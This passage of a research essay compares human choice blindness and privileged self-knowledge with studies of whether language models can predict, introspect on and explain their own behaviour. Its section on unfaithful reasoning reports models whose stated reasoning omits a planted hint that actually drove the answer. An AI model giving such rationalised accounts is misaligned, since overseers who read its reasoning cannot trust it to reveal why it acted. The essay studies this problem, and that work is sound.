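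Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent when those they mentioned later are included. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. When they missed a swap, most explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, which can't have been the reason for the original choice. For example, a man who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Other people gave reasons that fitted only the face they had really chosen, such as a smile that was missing from the photograph in their hand, so some memory of the original choice could survive.

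Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between these explanations and those for choices the experimenter had left alone. A listener therefore couldn't have used a speaker's confidence to tell the false explanations from the others. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that later interviews ruled out that participants had noticed the swaps but were afraid to mention them.

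Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the swap with jam and tea in a shop. Customers noticed at most a third of the swaps, and at most half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Choice blindness, as Johansson and colleagues call the effect, shows that people can produce a normal-sounding explanation without consulting the reason for their original choice. This doesn't mean that people usually invent their reasons, because the trick gives them false evidence about what they chose. Even a person with good access to his reasons might trust the photograph in his hand over his memory.

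### When people know more than observers

The best recent evidence for privileged access comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices and correlated them with each person's report. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists who read a description of the task with homes predicted an average correlation of 0.44.

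To apply Nisbett and Wilson's criterion, Morris and colleagues showed other people a participant's choices and paid them according to how accurately they inferred the weights. These observers averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the participants. The observers had seen every choice and had more reason to try hard, so the difference suggests participants were not just inferring their weights from their own behaviour.

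But participants may have known their tastes before the experiment began. Someone who has always hated traffic can report giving it a heavy weight without having observed how she chose. Nisbett and Wilson would call this access to content, not process. Morris and colleagues tested for such background knowledge and found that observers of similar age, sex and background to the participant did no better. This only partly answers the objection, since people with the same background can have different tastes. Participants were also less accurate about *how* they had combined the attributes. Only 35 to 47 per cent identified the right method, compared with 17 per cent expected by chance, though they again did better than observers. They had also been told at the start to pay attention to how they chose, which people rarely do when shopping.

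Ogilvie and Carruthers, in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, further object to arguments from accurate reports that knowing what influenced a decision does not show that this knowledge was conscious, or had any effect, when the person made the decision. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* describes another approach, which is to train people's attention with something unrelated to the choice, such as mindfulness meditation. If their reports then become more accurate, better theorising about themselves is a less likely explanation, because the training taught them nothing about how they choose.

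### Four kinds of self-explanation

A good self-explanation seems to require both a concept of reasons and access to the state that caused the action. An agent could have either without the other, so the table gives four cases. "Access" here means privileged access to the actual cause. A man who knows that he is hungry, but not whether hunger made him open the fridge, lacks this access.

| Concept of reasons | Access | What the self-explanation is | What would identify it |
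|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | A learned form of words | It suits familiar occasions but goes wrong for new combinations of belief and desire, whether the agent is explaining itself or others |
| No | Yes | An unexplained readout | It changes when the internal state changes and is more accurate than observers' guesses, but the agent can't work out what such a state would lead anyone to do |
| Yes | No | A rationalisation from outside | The agent explains others well, but observers with the same evidence explain the agent as accurately as it explains itself |
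| Yes | Yes | A report of the operative reason | The agent explains others well, and its report follows the actual cause even when its behaviour and circumstances stay the same |

The man at the fridge illustrates all four. He may say "I was hungry" only because people usually say that at fridges. He may reliably report an inner signal that comes before he opens the door, without knowing what it has to do with food. He may infer from the time of day and the open door that he must have been hungry. Or he may report the hunger that made him open it. The same person can also explain different choices in different ways. Someone who rationalises her choice of stockings may know why she turned down a flat on a noisy road.

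Researchers can't distinguish the last two cases by accuracy alone. Suppose hunger makes the man open the fridge nine times out of ten, and the beeping alarm makes him open it the other time. If he always infers that he was hungry, he will be right 90 per cent of the time and wrong every time the alarm was the cause. Researchers therefore need to compare occasions when he is hungry *and* the alarm is beeping, but only one of them makes him act. This is Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it. Researchers can rarely control or even know which reason made a person act, but with a machine they may be able to change the internal state that produces the action and see whether the explanation changes too.

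A better theory of other people would make the man's rationalisations more accurate, because he would learn to take the beeping into account. It would also make his remaining mistakes harder to detect. He would cite a desire and a belief that he really had and that made his action sensible, so neither he nor his listeners would have an obvious reason to doubt him. He may not learn from experience either. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of an insomniac who blames the stress in his life. He can always find some stress to explain a bad night, and if he sleeps well at the most stressful time, he can conclude that the stress exhausted him.

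## Experiments on whether language models can predict and explain themselves

To explain its own behaviour, a system needs some knowledge of its own states, including what it does and doesn't know. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, Ackerman (2026) used a single game to compare how well language models judge their own knowledge and that of other players.

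### A game of asking, telling and passing

The model plays as A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. In each round it reads a short account of players putting objects into containers, moving them, and leaving or re-entering a room. Players inside the room know everything that happens there, while players outside learn only who comes and goes. The account ends by naming a player who will have to say what is in one of the containers. A right answer earns that player's team one point. Before then, the model can pay half a point to ask or tell another player what a container holds, or it can pass for free. There are four tasks:

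- **Own knowledge.** The model will have to answer. If it has stayed in the room since the object went in, it should pass. If it left while others stayed, somebody may have moved the object, so it should ask B.
- **Teammate's knowledge.** B will have to answer. The model should tell B what is in the container if the contents changed while B was outside, and pass if B saw everything.
- **True or false belief.** B has left the room in every case. The model should speak up only if what B last saw is no longer true.
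- **Teammate or opponent.** The model should exchange information with B but not help C or D, though it may lie to them.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 on 26 scenarios, ten times each with different objects. A player who always chose the same one of the two plausible actions would score 50 per cent. Some models had to reply with an action alone, and others could write out their reasoning first. Without written reasoning, the most recent models did as well as people at modelling others, but none did notably better than chance at modelling their own knowledge. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect at modelling others, and some also reached the human level at modelling their own knowledge.

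Ackerman then ran two control experiments on seven of the more capable models, again without written reasoning. In one, a list of who knew what replaced the story. In the other, the model read the usual story but, instead of choosing an action, answered a direct question, such as whether it knew for certain what the box contained. The table gives average percentages of correct responses. One model did not follow the format of the direct questions, so the last column covers only six models.

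| Task | Usual game | Who knows what is listed | Direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | 53.2 | 91.9 | 61.5 |
| Teammate's knowledge | 89.3 | 98.1 | 95.0 |
| True or false belief | 64.3 | 97.4 | 99.7 |
| Teammate or opponent | 60.9 | 76.6 | not asked |

These models usually chose the right action once they had the list, so their main difficulty was working out who knew what, or using that information to choose an action. When asked directly, they nearly always reported B's false belief correctly, but they still did poorly on their own knowledge.

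The averages also show that the claim about matching people needs qualifying. GPT-5.2 scored 98.3 per cent on true or false belief, the task closest to the story of Maxi, but none of the other six models scored above 64. Ackerman also states that models older than GPT-5 failed every task without written reasoning. However, GPT-4o scored 90 per cent on the task about the teammate's knowledge.

Five of the seven models scored exactly 50 per cent on their own knowledge, the score a player would get by always passing. In one round, C puts an apple in the box, and the model then leaves the room while the others stay. GPT-5 passed when it had to answer immediately. When it could reason in writing first, it noted that the others might have moved the apple and asked B.

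But the tasks also differ in what the text describes. It describes a change that B misses, but it can't describe one that the model misses, so the model has to consider an event that the text leaves out. Readers of ordinary stories seldom need to do this. The models may therefore have failed because they treated the account as complete, not because they are worse at thinking about themselves than about others. A fairer test would compare the model's own case with one in which B and the model both leave and the opponents stay behind unobserved.

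Some evidence suggests that the models did keep track of what others knew. Adding irrelevant events to the story hardly affected models without written reasoning, but adding changes in who knew what made them less accurate. Such changes also made models with written reasoning less accurate when the task concerned others' knowledge, but not when it concerned their own. These models did better on tasks about their own knowledge when they called themselves "I" instead of "you" in their reasoning, although the heaviest users of "I" often just insisted that they knew.

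Ackerman recruited ten people through online chat channels about AI alignment, suspected that they were more intelligent and attentive than most, and used their scores only to check that the scenarios were clear. Each person saw each scenario once, and five scenarios concern the player's own knowledge, so the human score on that task comes from only 50 answers. That is too few to rank people against the best models or to estimate how often ordinary adults overlook their own ignorance. People could also think before acting, which makes them more comparable to models with written reasoning. The small sample doesn't affect the finding that models without written reasoning did not clearly beat chance, because the design of the game determines the chance level.

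The game does not test privileged access, since anyone who read the same account could work out that A had left the room and might be misinformed. A model that succeeds by reasoning in writing may judge itself just as it would judge B. Of the four kinds of self-explanation, this is closest to a rationalisation from outside, though a correct one. The game also tests only what the model knows, not why it acted.

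### Predicting one's own answers

Researchers can test for privileged access by comparing a model with an observer that has studied the model's behaviour. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) did this in *Looking Inward*, with models that are now old. They asked a model to predict some property of the answer it would give to a prompt, such as its second letter, without writing out the answer. If the model would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the right prediction was "u".

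Binder and colleagues trained one model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, then tested how well each predicted the first model's answers to new kinds of prompt. Llama 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's only 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself more accurately than Llama predicted it, by 49.4 per cent to 36.6 per cent. More examples would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples.

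In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it how its answers would change. Its predictions of its own answers matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time, so it had not simply memorised facts about itself.

However, a model could do all this by *self-simulation*. It could begin to compute its answer to the prompt and read off the second letter, without knowing why it would give that answer. Binder and colleagues suggest this mechanism themselves, and it fits their negative results. The models could not predict properties of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, and they could hardly compute such answers in advance.

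The models also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change their answer, a question closer to self-explanation. Llama predicted its own changes with 74.5 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 per cent. Binder and colleagues' positive results are therefore best classed as an unexplained readout. The models had information about what they would do that an observer lacked, but the task did not require them to connect it with any belief or desire.

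Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, questioned whether a model has privileged access to itself just because it predicts its own behaviour better than another model does. Two models may differ in what they learned and how they generalise, and a model is always most similar to itself, so it might have this advantage without introspecting. The best control is an observer almost identical to the model, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point.

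Song and colleagues tested 21 open models in this way, without training them to predict themselves. For pairs of slightly different sentences, they measured which sentence a model gave the higher probability and asked the model which was better English. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them more closely than they match those of a near-identical model. But near-identical models' probabilities matched the answers just as well, and the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. An experiment on choosing the next word of a text gave the same result.

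This null result comes from open models, and Song and colleagues accept that larger commercial models might do better. The probability of a sentence is also different from a belief or a desire. A person may know why she went to the shop even if she can't report how likely she is to use a certain phrase.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes another study by Song and colleagues, on whether models can report their *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly they choose words. A model told to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was. Another model that read the same prompt and sentence could infer the temperature just as accurately. The first model was clearly explaining itself as an outside observer would, because its report depended on the style of the text and not on the setting.

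*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects more generally that the tests it examined don't require a model to have access to its later computations. A linear probe, a simple classifier, did as well as the model's own reports using only the numbers that represent the words of the prompt before the model processes them. A broader review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible on certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

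### Reporting preferences acquired in training

Predicting an answer is different from reporting what influenced it. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a tendency, such as taking risks or writing insecure code. The models could then describe the tendency when asked, although the training examples never described it. Song and colleagues suggest that models may already have learned from ordinary text that people who write insecure code describe it as insecure. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that later work found that a single direction in a model's activations can account for such self-descriptions. If that direction also shifts the model's choices, it causes both the description and the behaviour, and the model could describe its behaviour without having observed it.

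In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) used preferences that no model could guess. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, was buying a flat. Each option had five attributes, such as ceiling height, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, but never included the weights in the training data.

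The researchers estimated from each model's later choices how much weight it gave each attribute, then asked it in separate conversations how heavily it was weighing them. The correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports from copies of the models that hadn't been trained on the choices were almost unrelated to those weights, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats can't explain the result.

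Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, where the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They also tested the models on 100 new characters whose tastes the researchers had not specified, so the models had to fill in those tastes themselves. Training raised the correlation for these characters from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. These figures are within the range that Morris and colleagues found for people reporting their own weights.

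The comparison with people is weaker than it looks from the numbers, because Plunkett and colleagues had no observers like those in Morris and colleagues' study. A model that has learned from 50 of Macbeth's choices might have worked out his tastes from those examples, as an outsider could. The model also chose on behalf of Macbeth, so its report could describe the character as much as the model itself. For the 100 new characters, a good guess about what such a person would want might be enough to produce an accurate report.

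Plunkett and colleagues say that they did not test whether the models were introspecting, and that training on choices may also have taught the models to report the weights correctly. The models could therefore have been reading the weights from their own internal states or inferring them accurately, as an outside observer might. In either case, the result shows that a model can state, with some precision, considerations that affect its choices and that nobody had described to it.

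### Noticing an inserted concept

Researchers can separate these possibilities by changing a model's internal state directly, as Lindsey (2026) did with several Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To isolate the concept of writing in capital letters, he recorded a model's activations on a text in capitals and subtracted its activations on a comparison text. He then added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, in which he told the model that someone might be inserting thoughts and asked whether it noticed any.

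In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed an inserted thought related to loudness or shouting. It gave this answer before the insertion had affected any text from which it could have inferred the concept. At the best layer and strength for the insertion, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. Other models did so less often. Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable.

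Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and that dependence must not run through the model's own earlier output. The model must also represent that it is in that state, and not merely be pushed into saying a word. Lindsey addresses this last condition only indirectly, by asking whether the model notices anything unusual, which requires a further step to answer. If he had asked what the model was thinking about, an inserted concept of love might have caused it to say "love" without that step.

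Another experiment comes closer to self-explanation. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally said that it was an accident. But when he also inserted the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model said it had meant to say the word. Its account of its intention therefore depended on an earlier internal state and not just on the text.

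But the account was false, since Lindsey had supplied the word. The case resembles choice blindness, except that the misleading evidence was inside the system. It shows that a report can reflect an internal state that didn't cause the behaviour. I would therefore class both of Lindsey's results as readouts of internal states, not as reports of the reason that produced the behaviour.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (July 2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal states that a model could put into words. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory that a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning while the rest stays automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a person who can describe a plan to go shopping but mostly doesn't notice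 the constant adjustments of their posture.

MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes a tool that researchers built called the Jacobian lens. It measures how a change in an activation affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts, and so identifies concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize". Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), describe the representations of these concepts as lying in a band of the model's intermediate layers.

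This could explain why models report some of their states and not others. If a state that drives a decision lies outside this set, the model may be unable to report it and may offer a plausible reason instead. But a concept can be available for speech without the model representing it as its own thought. A model about to mention bread may be representing only bread, not the fact that it is thinking about bread. The finding therefore shows where a report of the operative reason could get its content, but not that any particular report is accurate.

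### Explanations that leave out a cause

A language model's stated reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what actually led to the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts to bias models towards certain answers, then checked whether the models' step-by-step reasoning mentioned the cues. "Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think" reports that the reasoning did not always mention a cue that had influenced the answer. For example, a note in a medical question might suggest answer C. A model that would otherwise have chosen A then chooses C, and its reasoning discusses the symptoms but not the note.

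In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied this kind of test to reasoning models and found that they too sometimes used a hint without mentioning it. Their explanations resemble those of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who never mentioned that an item's position had affected their choice. If a model that has not seen the hint could give the same reasons for the answer, then the first model is rationalising its answer as an outside observer would.

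An omission is weaker evidence about what a model *can* report. Plunkett and colleagues point out that these tests measure whether a model mentions a cause unprompted, whereas they asked for one directly. A model might be able to report a hint's influence but leave it out as irrelevant to an argument about medicine. The hint may also have led the model to look for reasons in favour of C, which it then found persuasive.

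Tests with hints also become less useful as models improve, because hints mislead better models less often. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this the vanishing signal problem. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company stated that it had no viable dedicated evaluations for faithful reasoning.

### Scoring an explanation by prediction

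Mayne and colleagues measure how much a model's explanation of its answer helps an observer predict what the model will do next. In their example, a model checks two patients who differ only in age for heart disease and gives a different answer for each. An explanation of the first answer that mentions age should help an observer predict the second.

The observer is another language model, called the predictor. It sees the first case, the model's answer and the second case, and predicts the model's answer to the second case. It then makes a new prediction with the explanation in front of it. The score, *normalized simulatability gain*, is

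(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right in 70 per cent of cases without explanations and 79 per cent with them, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent, which is the share of its errors that the explanations removed. A score of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made the predictor less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, most of them from real data sets. The two cases in each pair differed in at most two features. Every model's explanations helped on average, with scores from 11 to 37 per cent. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used a similar procedure with people as well as language models making the predictions, and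 Mayne and colleagues count its results as positive too.

An explanation can score well without giving the reason the model used. Suppose a model bases its diagnosis on cholesterol but cites age. If older patients in the data tend to have higher cholesterol, the explanation will still help the predictor. A high score therefore shows only that the explanation fits the pattern of the model's answers. This is closer to Dennett's standard for attributing beliefs and goals, which is predictive success, than to Davidson's requirement that a reason cause the action it explains.

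A good explanation may also state only what any competent model would consider. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing a model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table gives the scores in per cent.

| Model family | Its own explanations | Explanations from other families |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
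| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

The substitutes achieved between 88 and 95 per cent of the original scores, so most of these explanations' benefit came from what a well-informed outsider would have said without access to the model that made the decision.

Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage, 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, to privileged self-knowledge. In most model families, some of it could come from the model's private written reasoning, but the Gemma models have no such reasoning and still had an advantage. Song and colleagues' objection still applies, because the substitute explanations always came from a different family, whose medical or moral assumptions may differ. A nearly identical model might have explained the answers just as well. Until somebody tests this, the small advantage is only suggestive evidence of privileged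 access.

In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, an explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. The principle would justify the first choice, but it can't explain both, and only the victims' sex had changed. Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar.

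Randomness explains some of these failures, because a model that gives different answers to the same question can't always be predicted correctly. Mayne and colleagues estimated that the best possible predictor would score 91.0 per cent for one Gemma model. The actual score was 34.9 per cent, so most of the shortfall had another cause.

The kind of explanation also matters. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same method, comparing predictions made with and without an explanation, to see whether a model's own rationales help more or less than descriptions of which parts of the input influenced its answer. Such descriptions might help a predictor even if they gave no belief or desire that made the answer sensible.

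### Modelling others and knowing oneself

When the models Ackerman tested answered without written reasoning, their scores on the tasks about other players generally correlated with one another, but none correlated with the score on a model's own knowledge. That score also did not improve in newer or generally more capable models. If models used the same ability to explain themselves and to understand others, one would expect the two skills to improve together. The difference between the two was much less apparent when models reasoned in writing, perhaps because they could then apply the same explicit reasoning to everyone in the story.

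The lack of correlation is only weak evidence that the skills are separate, because no model without written reasoning did notably better than chance in tests of self-knowledge. Scores ranged from 15.0 to 62.5 per cent among 14 models whose results Ackerman lists, but several were far below chance. A model that scores 15 per cent may tend to choose the wrong action rather than have less self-knowledge than one that scores 50, so differences in score may be a poor measure of self-knowledge. The result also concerns whether models recognise what they don't know, not whether they can explain their actions. No study described here measured both how well a model understands others' reasons and how accurately it reports its own.

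In Mayne and colleagues' study, larger Qwen models gave more useful explanations than smaller ones, but there was no clear trend with size among the commercial models. General ability might improve a model's explanations without improving its access to its own decision-making. A capable model can explain another model's decision well because it understands the subject and the kinds of consideration that matter, and the same knowledge will improve its explanations of its own decisions. Binder and colleagues' experiment is the main evidence that models also have some access to their own decision-making, since the weaker model predicted its own behaviour better than the stronger model predicted it.

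Training models to describe themselves has had clearer but narrow effects. In Binder and colleagues' tests, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting its own answers from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent, but the trained models did not get consistently better at other tests of self-knowledge or at coordinating with copies of themselves. Plunkett and colleagues' training made GPT-4o more accurate at reporting how much weight it gave each attribute when choosing between options. The improvement carried over to preferences the researchers had not trained into the model, but they tested only this kind of choice.

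Higher accuracy also doesn't show that training has given a model access to its own states. Training may instead have taught the model more about how models like it generally behave, or a direct route from the question to the right answer. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trains models to report low-level internal signals that researchers can manipulate to check whether the report depends on the signal. According to its title, this reduces "causal bypass", in which a report can be right without depending on the state it describes. The results don't settle whether models have privileged access without such training. The signals are also much simpler than a belief or a desire, so a model could learn to report them accurately and still not know why it acted.
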